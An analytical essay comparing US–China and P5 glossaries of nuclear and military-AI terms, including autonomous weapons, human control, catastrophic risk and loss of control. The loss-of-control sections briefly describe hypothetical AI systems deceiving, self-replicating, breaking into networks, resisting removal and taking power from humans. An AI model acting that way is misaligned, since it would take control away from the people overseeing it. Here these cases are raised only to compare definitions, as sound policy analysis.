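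Almost none of the 2008 glossary's definitions appear in the 2015 P5 glossary, which suggests that the working group didn't start from the 2008 text. Of the 24 terms that the 2008 glossary defines or explains from "acquisition strategy" through "Cooperative Threat Reduction Program", the 2015 glossary defines only one, "continuous inspection". The consensus rule can explain the absence of "compellence" and "containment strategy", but not the absence of "circular error probable", a measure of missile accuracy.

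The translations overlap much more. Ten terms in the same early pages of the 2008 glossary also appear in the 2015 one, and nine have the same Chinese translation. Most of these are standard terms that any competent translator would render the same way, such as "atmospheric nuclear test" and "burnup". "Account balance" (账面平衡) is slightly stronger evidence of a link between the glossaries, because an ordinary bookkeeping phrase is an unlikely choice for a list of key nuclear terms.

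The two glossaries differ on the tenth term, "comprehensive safeguards agreement". The 2008 teams translated "safeguards" as 保障监督, which combines "guarantee" and "supervision", while the P5 group used only 保障 ("guarantee"). The word is central to both books, so the P5 group either worked independently or knew the 2008 translation and rejected it.

The texts support a weaker claim than the one the National Academies make. The 2008 project probably gave some people in Beijing and Washington the idea that such a glossary was possible, and it may have supplied a starting list of terms, but it doesn't seem to have supplied many of the definitions. A list of the working group's members, or an account by one of them, would be much better evidence than anything in the two books.

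### A substitute for disarmament, or groundwork for it

The case against the P5 glossary is that it let five governments report progress on disarmament without giving up any weapons. They presented both editions to the review conferences as a step under Action 5 of the plan that NPT members had agreed in 2010. The first of Action 5's seven parts calls on the nuclear powers to move rapidly toward reducing the world's stockpile of nuclear weapons, and others ask them to reduce the role of those weapons in their policies and the risk of accidental use. Their forewords quote only the last part, on transparency and mutual confidence. Their own definition of disarmament could even cover a glossary, as a "measure contributing" to a world without nuclear weapons.

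The criticism is fair in what it reports, but its claim about what the glossary displaced is less convincing. The working group held seven short meetings in eight years, and it's hard to believe that the five powers would otherwise have spent those days negotiating cuts. If the glossary did harm, it was mainly by giving them something to present as progress.

The glossary's defenders can point to two benefits, the first of which is that the five countries got used to working together. Their officials had to go through technical subjects line by line, with China as chair, and they kept meeting when relations were bad. Their second round of meetings began in February 2019, the month the United States announced that it was withdrawing from its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. For China, which had no experience negotiating nuclear treaties of that kind, the practice may have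 been worth more than the text. This is plausible, but a finished glossary can't show whether the people who wrote it came to understand or trust each other better.

The record is weaker on the other benefit, a base for talks on doctrine, which Rademaker thought Washington wanted. After ten years, the official vocabulary of strategy had grown from one term to four, and none of the four requires a government to explain when it would use its weapons. The discussions about what to leave out may have been more revealing than the entries, as Raymond Jeanloz found with the discussions in 2008. But the governments left the differences they found out of the book, while the American and Chinese scientists published at least some of theirs, as in the entry on "active defense".

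No third edition seems to have appeared by 2026, although the five said in 2015 that they intended to revise and update the glossary. In 2022 the P5 Working Group promised only to continue discussing its topics. The glossary still defines missiles and launchers in language much like that of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

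## The Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries of military AI terms

The Brookings and CISS teams each wrote their own definitions for a shared list of terms, so they didn't need to agree on each definition. This let them publish entries on "autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control", which are about as contentious in military AI as "no first use" is in nuclear policy. The P5 glossary left out "no first use" because its entries required consensus.

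The talks behind the glossaries grew out of a special session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. Afterward, Brookings asked Fu Ying, the chair of CISS, about a US–China dialogue on the subject. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, gave this account at a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Fu launched the project with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, and the teams first met in October 2019.

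Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue for Brookings, recalled at the webinar that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the best human players of the board game Go. The two countries had hardly any channel for discussing it. He also worried that each side might rush out unsafe military systems if it believed the other didn't understand how AI fails. So in the early rounds, each team wrote memos explaining how it understood a topic and sent them to the other team before the meeting. Meserole thought the memos on how AI fails were among the most useful. The parallel glossaries seem to be a public version of this exchange.

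The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from CISS. They met online during the pandemic and otherwise in third countries. The later rounds took place in Bali, Venice, Munich, Dubai and Munich again, with between 30 and a little over 40 people at each, according to Tsinghua CISS notices from *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) to *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue has two donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and Minderoo seems to have become the more important. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense who leads the American team, said in January 2025 that the dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo.

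### How one manual became two glossaries

The original plan, at least in Beijing, seems to have been a single book. In April 2024, Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) described a joint working group that would compile a "comprehensive AI terms and concepts manual" from the two countries' official and authoritative documents. CISS had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the two sides had reached "joint interpretation" of 25. Later that month, Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote of "consensus on 25 terms" in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*.

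But Brookings wrote, also in April, that the teams hadn't looked for shared definitions. Both accounts can be true if "joint interpretation" meant that each team explained how it read a term, even if their readings differed. The texts the teams published that August fit this weaker meaning much better than "consensus".

The main stated reason for writing two texts was to avoid vague compromise wording. The teams probably had other reasons. Neither could speak for its government, so a jointly signed definition of "autonomous weapons" would have had little authority, and it might have embarrassed members who hoped to hold office or still worked for a military university. R. David Edelman, an American participant, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust, and that governments could deny anything that came out of such talks. Two separate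 texts are easier to deny than one with both countries' names on it, and easier to revise, since each team can change its own definitions without the other's consent.

The teams talked through 23 terms in Bali in June 2024. Dong Ting of CISS ran that session with Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University, as Tsinghua CISS reported. Brookings (2024) published the American glossary on August 30. The Chinese one is Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Both texts cover the same 26 headings, in the same five groups and the same order: weapons, platforms, technologies, command and control, and the relationship between humans and machines. (The teams added ten more terms in 2025 and 2026, most of them about risk.)

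The list mixes the vocabularies of the two militaries. The American text has the heading "chain of decision", with six steps in parentheses, such as "target confirmation" and "task reset". CISS defined all six steps, but Brookings defined none of them and instead gave four terms from American targeting doctrine, such as "positive identification". The heading almost certainly came from the Chinese side. "Chain of command" and "decision point" look like American proposals, because CISS began both entries by naming the nearest concept "in the Chinese context". Each team therefore had to define some terms it would not have chosen, which helps show where the two vocabularies don't match.

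### What each side claims for its definitions

Brookings explains that the US experts took definitions from government publications where they could, but that the definitions are "in no case" official or authoritative. They are interim, and official policy will supersede them. CISS attached no comparable notice to its text. The only hint about its status is the word "interim" in the title.

A reader could easily conclude that the Chinese definitions are closer to official policy, and the list of authors supports that conclusion. Of the 14 members of the CISS working group, two were professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and two were retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at China's National Defense University. Brookings thanked its own experts without naming them.

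According to the footnotes, most of the American entries quote the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, its AI strategies, or its directive on autonomous weapons. Others come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, or from a commission on AI that Congress set up. The entry for "meaningful human control" uses a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

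CISS had good official sources for hardware and computing, including the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, a 2022 national standard for AI terminology and two white papers on AI standards. But the last seven entries, on command, human control and the relationship between humans and machines, cite no sources. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed war games for the dialogue, said at the 2025 webinar that the United States had published its policies on military AI and that the Americans were "still waiting" for similar statements from China. The lack of sources is consistent with her complaint. These entries give a well-connected working group's view of the subjects on which Americans most wanted to know the PLA's, so they are useful but shouldn't be quoted as Chinese doctrine.

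### Six terms side by side

The wording below is condensed from the two texts, and "none" means that CISS cited no source.

| Term | US definition | US source | Chinese definition | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence | Pentagon AI strategy, 2018 | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence | White paper on AI standards, 2018 |
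| Autonomous weapons | Weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Pentagon directive, 2023 | No single definition; divides them into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems | China's paper for UN talks, 2022 |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions and know enough to act lawfully; the weapon is tested and its operators trained | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Humans confirm at critical points, such as before a strike | None |
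| Chain of command | The succession of commanding officers through which command is exercised | Pentagon dictionary, 2021 | A continuous line of authority from the top to the basic combat unit; also "command relationship" | None |
| Transparency | The extent to which information about an AI system is available to individuals | NIST draft, 2022 | Humans can clearly understand, explain and trust what a system does, without harm to national interests | None |
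| Trustworthy AI | AI built to align with society's core values and minimize harm | Pentagon strategy for responsible AI, 2022 | People-centered AI that is reliable, explainable, traceable and always under human control | None |

The Pentagon defines artificial intelligence as something machines can do, while the Chinese white paper defines it as a field of work that includes theories. This difference rarely matters in conversation but could matter in an agreement. A promise not to pass "military AI" to other countries would cover research methods under the Chinese definition but might cover only working machines under the American one.

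The two definitions of "chain of command" match more closely, but the American one refers to a series of officers and the Chinese one to a relationship that commanders can rearrange when operations require it. In a crisis, an American trying to find out which Chinese officer could call off a drone would need to know the arrangement in force that day, because that officer might not be the unit's usual superior. CISS also left out the political commissars, who share authority with the commanders of PLA units. An American reader would probably want to know where they fit in.

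In the Chinese definition, CISS wrote that transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests" or to the interests of stakeholders. A Chinese ministry could therefore call a system transparent while withholding any detail it considered sensitive. The P5 glossary's definition of transparency has a similar exception, so the idea is not unique to AI or to China. The American definition has no such exception, but it only treats transparency as a matter of degree and creates no duty to disclose anything.

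The Pentagon concedes in its strategy that defining "trustworthy AI" in a testable way "remains a work in progress", and that nobody has a method for measuring how much users trust an AI system. CISS wrote mainly about what developers should do, using Chinese policy language such as "AI for good", a people-centered approach and the well-being of humanity. An engineer couldn't use either text to decide whether a system is trustworthy.

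The entry on meaningful human control is the best argument for the parallel form. CISS wrote that this "is not an official military term" and that scholars had developed it in their papers, then offered "our understanding" of it. An American diplomat pressing China to accept "meaningful human control" can learn from the entry that the phrase has no fixed meaning in Chinese doctrine, so a Chinese officer who hesitates over it may not be objecting to the idea.

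The American entry for "meaningful human control" needs a similar warning but doesn't have one. Its source is the think-tank primer, because the Pentagon uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American glossary quotes that phrase two headings away, under "trustworthy AI". A Chinese reader could easily mistake Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions for US policy.

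The two versions also differ on when a human has to decide. CISS wanted people to confirm at critical points such as target verification and the moment before a strike. Horowitz and Scharre required operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. An operator who knew enough about the target area and how the weapon behaves could arguably do that at launch.

### How each text classifies an autonomous weapon

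The American entry on autonomous weapons copies its definition from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A weapon is autonomous under this definition if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can watch and override. A missile that flies to a target its operator has chosen is not autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

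The Chinese material is harder to find. Under "autonomous weapons", CISS reprinted an argument about policy from China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which Beijing submitted to UN talks in Geneva. It doesn't define the term there. The nearest thing to a definition comes four headings earlier, under "weapons system", where CISS listed five traits of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon from the same Chinese government position:

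- **Lethality:** it carries enough to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission.
- **Irreversibility:** nobody can stop it after activation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns by interacting with its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans predicted.

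An unacceptable weapon "should meet, but not be limited to" these traits. This most naturally means that a weapon needs all five, and perhaps others, before China would ban it. "Not be limited to" could instead mean that China might later add other kinds of unacceptable weapon, which would widen the ban. CISS didn't comment on the phrase.

An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, allow human intervention at any time and comply with the laws of war. China proposed prohibiting unacceptable systems and regulating acceptable ones.

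A hypothetical drone that hunts air-defense radars illustrates the difference. An operator launches it toward an area where he expects to find some. It circles for two hours, compares the signals it picks up with a stored list, and dives at the first match without human approval. Its warhead can kill the radar's crew. Its software never changes in flight, and the operator can switch it off by radio at any time.

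Under the American text, this drone is an autonomous weapon because it selects and attacks a target without further human input. Its off switch only puts it in the operator-supervised group. Under the Chinese text, it has only one of the five traits, lethality. It isn't fully autonomous or irreversible, because the operator can intervene. It also attacks only the radars on its list, so it isn't indiscriminate, and it doesn't learn. It is therefore not unacceptable, and China could call it acceptable if it is reliable and its operators follow the laws of war.

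| Version of the drone | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can switch it off throughout the flight | Autonomous, operator-supervised | One trait of five; probably acceptable |
| Jamming cuts the radio link after launch | Autonomous | Not clearly unacceptable; hard to call acceptable |
| The designers leave out the off switch | Autonomous | At most three traits of five; neither unacceptable nor acceptable |

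The version with no off switch is the most troubling. It falls outside the class that China would ban because it is selective and doesn't learn. It also falls outside the acceptable class, which requires that humans be able to intervene at any time. Many of the weapons that worry people fall into this gap between the two Chinese categories. Even a drone that attacked every vehicle it saw would escape the ban if its software stayed the same, though the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

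Any weapon with all five traits would be nearly useless, so a government gives up very little by promising never to build one. Such a weapon would kill regardless of target, nobody could recall it, and its makers couldn't predict what it would do, so it would be as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy.

In the passage that CISS reprinted, China defends a narrow ban by pointing out that autonomy in a reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern, and that autonomy at one stage of an attack needn't make the attack indiscriminate. It also argues that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defenses and their right to use the technology peacefully. These are good reasons not to ban everything autonomous, but they don't explain why a weapon should need all five traits before a ban applies. Seven European countries proposed a much simpler test at the same UN talks.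 They wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will.

The American definition is far broader, but it isn't a ban. As Qi Haotian of Peking University explains in the CISS collection, designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These requirements are light, and the Pentagon can still build the radar-hunting drone. The Chinese text attaches severe consequences to its category but puts very few weapons in it, so neither text would stop its own country from building a weapon it is likely to want.

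A sentence such as "both countries oppose the use of lethal autonomous weapons" could mislead. Americans who read it with the directive in mind would think China had renounced a large class of drones and missiles, including some defensive ones. Chinese readers could take it to mean only weapons with the five traits. The parallel glossaries make this misunderstanding much easier to spot, although a reader has to combine two separate Chinese entries to see it.

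The American definition in the comparison may change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the definition to include software that chooses targets, even if it isn't part of any single weapon. A week after the order, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about a rapid update. "Autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning even in American debate, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition either. Under the Brookings entry's own terms, any new Pentagon definition replaces the one it gives, but readers in Beijing won't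 know about the change unless someone updates the page.

### What the parallel form leaves undone

Two teams writing separately can misunderstand a heading without noticing, as happened with "intelligent cluster/swarm systems". The Americans defined it as a group of robots or drones that coordinate their actions. CISS gave two definitions. One, for "swarm intelligence", is reasonably close. The other, from the national standard, is for an "artificial intelligence cluster", meaning a group of computing units under unified control, such as servers in a data center. The mix-up probably arose because the Chinese word 集群 (*jiqun*) can refer to a drone swarm or a server cluster, and a quick comparison of the two texts would have caught it.

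The teams noticed their trouble distinguishing "autonomy" from "intelligence", but Xiao and Zhu reported that differences remained. For "intelligent weapons", the Americans had no Pentagon definition to quote, so they borrowed one from NIST in which the intelligence of an unmanned system is its ability to exercise "contextual autonomous capability". This makes intelligence a kind of autonomy. CISS drew on the views of Chinese scholars over 20 years and defined intelligent weapons by their technology, such as AI and sensors, which gives them some ability to make decisions and attack on their own. A simple mine that explodes when a ship passes acts without an operator but contains no AI. Whether it counts as autonomous, intelligent, both or neither depends on the distinction the teams left unresolved.

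The texts are also of little use to translators. The 2008 glossary gave every term in both languages, with pinyin, but the English editions of the AI glossaries don't give the Chinese word for any term. An interpreter therefore can't use them to choose between two Chinese words for "control", or to learn which one a Chinese official means.

The two teams also did not write an agreed account of where their usages differ, as the 2008 teams did for "active defense", so readers who compare the texts may misjudge the differences. For instance, the classification of the radar-hunting drone above is only a reading of the two texts, and Chinese officials might respond that "human control" was always meant to exclude a drone with no off switch.

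### Whether the glossary is "shared"

At the 2025 webinar, Andrew Forrest, the Australian businessman who founded Minderoo, praised "a common glossary". *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), China Daily's report on the event, described a "shared glossary" that gave experts from both countries a "common framework". It attributed "shared glossary", in paraphrase, to Kahl. In the transcript, Kahl said only that the teams had worked together to build "a glossary", so "shared" may be the reporter's word. Xiao mentioned the P5 glossary as a precedent and asked why China and the United States shouldn't reach some consensus on a joint glossary too. The automated transcript is garbled at that point, but she seems to have meant that a joint glossary was still a goal.

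"Shared" is accurate for the list of headings, and for a few of the definitions too. Brookings quotes a NIST definition of an unmanned system as an electro-mechanical system "able to exert its power to perform designed missions". Tsinghua CISS has one "capable of exerting its power to perform designated missions". CISS gives no source, but nobody arrives at such odd phrasing independently. For uncrewed boats, aircraft and submarines the two texts are close enough that a reader could use either one. (Missiles are an exception, and the confusion is American. NIST excludes them from unmanned systems, while the Pentagon's dictionary calls a guided missile an unmanned vehicle.)

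The word "shared" is wrong for the terms that matter most in arms control. The texts show that China had not accepted the Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, and that the two countries had not agreed on what human control requires, though someone who knew the project only from the newspaper might suppose otherwise.

Dong Ting defended the project as more than an effort to agree on definitions. "It's about understanding why we define things differently," she said, according to China Daily. Her example was meaningful human control. In discussing that term, she said, the teams were mapping how their technological traditions, security cultures and perceptions of risk shaped their thinking about AI.

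This is a good reason to hold the discussions. A negotiator who knows why the other side avoids a phrase can look for a different one, and a definition alone doesn't include the reason. But the published entries contain almost none of these reasons. CISS explained that "meaningful human control" isn't an official term, but not why it wanted a human to confirm each strike. The Americans gave no reasons. The Chinese text on "autonomous weapons" includes an argument, but only because CISS copied a UN paper that contained one.

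It's also hard to be sure that the reasons are national. At the webinar, Dong explained why Chinese experts seemed more doubtful than Americans about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or surpass human thinking in every area. She cited a Chinese tradition of seeing intelligence as something that grows through experience, and investors who expect Chinese start-ups to make money quickly. Xiao added that Chinese experts were having a "fierce debate" about the subject, which one definition per country can't show.

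A short joint note under each disputed term would have come closer to what Dong described, without requiring either team to change its own definition. Under meaningful human control, the teams could have written that CISS expects a person to confirm the target before a strike, and that the American definition may allow the last human decision to come at launch.

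## How the two sides defined AI risk terms

The Brookings and CISS teams moved from weapons and command to AI risks in 2025. Nearly 40 people met in Munich on February 13 and 14, and the first of three sessions covered terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 risk terms, and each then defined nine of them. Brookings published its nine definitions on March 15, and CISS released its report a week later.

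The CISS summary doesn't name the other eleven terms or explain why the teams dropped them. "Loss of control" may have been one of them, because the teams took it up later. On January 20, 2026, Brookings added one more term to its glossary without announcing which. Tsinghua CISS posted a paper the same day that defines only "loss of control", so this is almost certainly the new term.

The American glossary now has ten risk terms, whose definitions have less official backing than those of the military terms, most of which quote the Pentagon. Of the ten, only the definition of "AI governability" quotes Pentagon policy. The American experts took the definition of "dual-use technology" (goods that have both civil and military uses) from a European Union control list and based four others on books from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military. They cited nothing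 for the remaining four, which include "loss of control" and "strategic stability".

### The 20% and 50% thresholds

The American experts defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or immediately make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, even if only temporarily. They used the same thresholds for an existential risk, but applied them to the whole world. Neither definition refers to AI or includes a minimum probability, so a large nuclear war or a pandemic could qualify.

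Brookings credits both percentages to *How Much Is Enough?*, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith's book about Pentagon planning in the 1960s, in which both men had taken part. The Pentagon then wanted to be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry, even after a Soviet surprise attack. It judged that no Soviet leader would risk such losses. The numbers were therefore an estimate of what would deter a government, and nobody meant them as the point at which a society can't recover. (The Soviet Union had lost about 14% of its people in the Second World War and had become a superpower afterward.)

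The table applies the thresholds to invented events, assuming populations of 340 million for the United States, 1.4 billion for China and 8.2 billion for the world. Infrastructure and the environment stay above the 50% line in each event unless noted otherwise.

| Event | Share affected | American definition | Existential in the usual sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 million Americans permanently harmed | 19.7% of the nation | Neither | No |
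| 69 million Americans permanently harmed | 20.3% of the nation | Catastrophic | No |
| Everyone in China killed | 17% of the world | Catastrophic | No |
| 1.7 billion people permanently harmed | 20.7% of the world | Existential | No |
| 51% of the world's infrastructure down for an hour, nobody harmed | 51% of the world | Existential | No |
| AI systems permanently take all power from humans, nobody physically harmed | None | Probably neither | Yes |

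Any numerical threshold treats nearly identical events differently, so the first two rows are not a strong objection. The third is more serious because the death of every person in China would not count as existential by headcount, which a Chinese reader could reasonably find strange.

The infrastructure threshold has the opposite problem, because it has no minimum duration. A software fault that stopped just over half of a country's infrastructure for an hour would count as catastrophic, while one that stopped 49% for a year would not, unless it also permanently harmed a fifth of the population. The definition also doesn't specify whether to measure infrastructure by facilities, capacity or monetary value, so the same blackout could meet the threshold by one measure and miss it by another.

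"Existential risk" normally has a much narrower meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for threats that would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its future. The American definition also includes disasters from which the world could recover within days. But it seems to exclude the takeover in the last row of the table, which many people who worry about advanced AI consider existential. The American experts didn't define "harm", however, and if losing all political power is a permanent harm, the takeover easily passes the 20% threshold.

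Definitions of "catastrophic risk" also vary widely, even within the United States. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models uses the term for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The American glossary's threshold for the United States is 68 million people. A Chinese official who learned the term from the glossary would badly misread an American company's safety report written to comply with the California law.

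Some Chinese experts doubt that "existential risk" is a neutral term. Dong Ting, who worked on the glossaries, argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is AI's biggest risk?") that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems. She argues that it also presents American companies as both the source of the danger and the partners that governments need to control it.

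She is right that companies gain standing in public debate by describing their own products as potentially world-ending. But the glossary's definition doesn't mention frontier models or companies, and Chinese officials use similar language, so the fear is evidently not just American. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, calls for preventing loss-of-control risks that "threaten the survival and development of humanity".

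### What counts as "loss of control"

The American experts defined loss of control as a situation in which humans are "unable to direct or oversee" an AI system. They added that this could result from misalignment (the system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) or from the system's ability to deceive, improve itself and replicate itself.

The Chinese definition appears in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a short bilingual paper. Its author, Li Qiang, directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. Unlike the English editions of the earlier AI glossaries, the paper prints the Chinese term, 失控 (*shikong*), beside the English.

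Li concedes that Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, so he starts from the ordinary meaning of "control" and treats loss of control as its absence. He quotes a scenario from the governance framework in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. Under his own definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans can't exercise effective oversight and intervention. This definition doesn't require any of the events in the scenario. Leaving out self-awareness was sensible, because there is no agreed test for it and a system could escape its operators without it.

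The word "or" makes the Chinese definition far broader than the American one. Under the Chinese definition, a system that pursues the wrong objective is out of control even if its operator can switch it off immediately. The American definition seems to require that people can neither direct nor oversee the system, which is the ordinary meaning of "unable to direct or oversee." Under Li's definition, a system is also out of control if people can watch it but not intervene.

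Many researchers use a third, stricter sense, in which loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The table compares how the three senses apply to some hypothetical incidents.

| Incident | Brookings | Tsinghua CISS | Strict sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer-service bot grants refunds against company policy until a manager turns it off | No | Yes | No |
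| A terrorist gets instructions for a nerve agent from a chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| An engineer sees an AI agent deleting files but can't stop it for ten minutes | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A test agent breaks into another company's network, and its developers notice and stop it after three days | Arguable | Yes | No |
| A system copies itself across the internet and defeats every attempt to remove it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

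Many times a day, AI systems such as the refund bot fail to do what people intended, so loss of control is already routine under the broad Chinese definition. If the two governments promised to notify each other of "any loss of control over an AI system", China would seem to have to send Washington trivial reports constantly, while the Americans would have almost nothing to send. Each side might then suspect the other of bad faith.

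The nerve-agent case comes from one of two specific kinds of loss of control that Li lists. He quotes the governance framework on terrorists who use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons. In English, people would usually call this "misuse" or "proliferation", since the terrorist directs the chatbot quite successfully. What has escaped control is the knowledge. The English version of the passage also contains an unfortunate slip, "without insufficient management", which reverses the Chinese. (The Chinese blames a failure to manage the knowledge effectively.)

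The other specific kind, from a Chinese white paper on AI agents, is "behavioral loss of control", in which an AI agent leaves its set path and causes unpredictable physical consequences. The network break-in might not qualify if it damaged only data, but it still meets Li's general definition because the agent did something nobody intended.

Whether the break-in fits the American definition depends on timing. For three days the developers neither directed nor oversaw the agent, but they could have done both if they had been paying attention. It is unclear whether "unable" covers people who didn't know what was happening, and the same doubt would arise in most real incidents of this kind.

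A scale could avoid some of these arguments. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, sorts cases by severity and persistence into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. The refund bot would presumably be a deviation, and the system that nobody can remove would be strict loss of control. Li seems to have had a similar idea, because his paper ends with a chart of risk against the level of control, from "loss of control" to "absolute control". But the Playbook uses economic impact as a stand-in for severity and persistence, which would underrate military incidents that do little or no economic damage, as might happen if an AI system nearly caused a missile launch.

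Other Chinese authors use "loss of control" even more loosely. In a reply to an American colleague on Tsinghua CISS's website, "technological development" itself is at risk of escaping control, because rivalry between countries drives it too fast. This could happen even if every AI system did what it was told. A delegate who complains of "loss of control" in this sense is making an argument about competition, and perhaps about American export controls, which an American expecting a discussion of rogue software could miss.

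### Control as engineers and lawyers understand it

The American text distinguishes two ideas that Li's general definition combines. "AI controllability" is the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making process and output. "AI governability", which comes from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, covers designing a system to do its job, detecting unintended consequences, and disengaging or deactivating the system if it misbehaves.

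Engineers still can't fully explain how a large language model reaches a particular answer. Under the American definition, such a model is therefore at best partly controllable, even if its operators can shut it down at any time. This makes a lack of full controllability normal for current AI, unlike loss of control, which is an emergency. Li's definition doesn't make this distinction because it treats loss of control as the absence of control.

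As a lawyer, he offered two tests from international law that might help. Courts have used them to decide when a government is responsible for what an armed group does:

- **Overall control:** the government finances, trains, equips or supports the group, and also organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions.
- **Effective control:** the government gave direct orders for the particular act.

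Li suggests replacing "an organized armed group" with "the AI system" and applying both tests by analogy. For example, the army that built the radar-hunting drone from the previous section and planned its mission has overall control of it. But the army arguably lacks effective control, because the operator only sent the drone to an area and never ordered an attack on the particular radar it selected. The same would be true of nearly any weapon that selects its own targets.

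The analogy has two weaknesses. The tests establish who is responsible, not who can stop the machine. An army that paid for a drone and planned its mission could have overall control of it, yet have no way to call it back. The stricter test could also let a government reduce its responsibility by giving its weapons more autonomy, because it would be responsible only for attacks it ordered directly. Li doesn't propose this, and other legal rules might well prevent it, but diplomats should be wary of adopting "effective control" unchanged in an AI agreement.

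### Escalation and crises that nobody can stop

In the American definitions, escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of military activity that crosses a threshold, or provokes a response that does. The threshold only has to be significant to one participant, so a government can escalate without knowing it.

Escalation is "intentional" if the state meant it to happen. "Unintentional" escalation covers two situations. In one, a drone sinks a crewed ship because its software misidentified the ship as a decoy. In the other, an officer deliberately sinks an unmanned boat, assuming the enemy won't much mind losing a machine, but the enemy treats it as an act of war. Writers on escalation often call the first kind "accidental" and the second "inadvertent". The distinction is useful because better engineering might have prevented the first, while the officer in the second needed to know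 what the other side regards as serious.

Chinese military thinkers have traditionally been more confident that governments can manage escalation. According to Lawfare, most Chinese theory of military crises predates military AI and holds that China can control escalation and even benefit from it. Some Chinese defense scholars now disagree, and expect AI to make conventional wars more likely to escalate out of control and nuclear clashes more likely. Their articles are academic work, not PLA guidance, but they suggest that "unintentional escalation" is becoming a more important category in Chinese thinking as well.

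The most unusual of the nine terms from 2025 is "out of control AI-powered military crisis". The American experts gave it two meanings. The first is a technological chain reaction that begins with an AI-powered military asset and that governments can't stop quickly, or at all. Either a technical failure or the asset's design specifications could start it, so the asset may be working as intended.

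In the second meaning, a government uses an AI-powered asset, whether on purpose, by accident or without authorization, and the governments involved lose confidence in their own judgment. They can't tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side's escalation is deliberate. This can happen without any machine being out of control. For example, a Chinese air-defense system might lock its radar onto an American drone, and the drone might fire. Both systems may have followed their programming, but neither government would know whether a person on the other side had decided to act.

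Xiao Qian of CISS describes almost the same danger in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. As AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, she writes, governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from unintended escalation or a deliberate attack, and this uncertainty could itself be destabilizing in a crisis. An expert on each side seems to have the same worry, which is more encouraging than agreement on a vague phrase.

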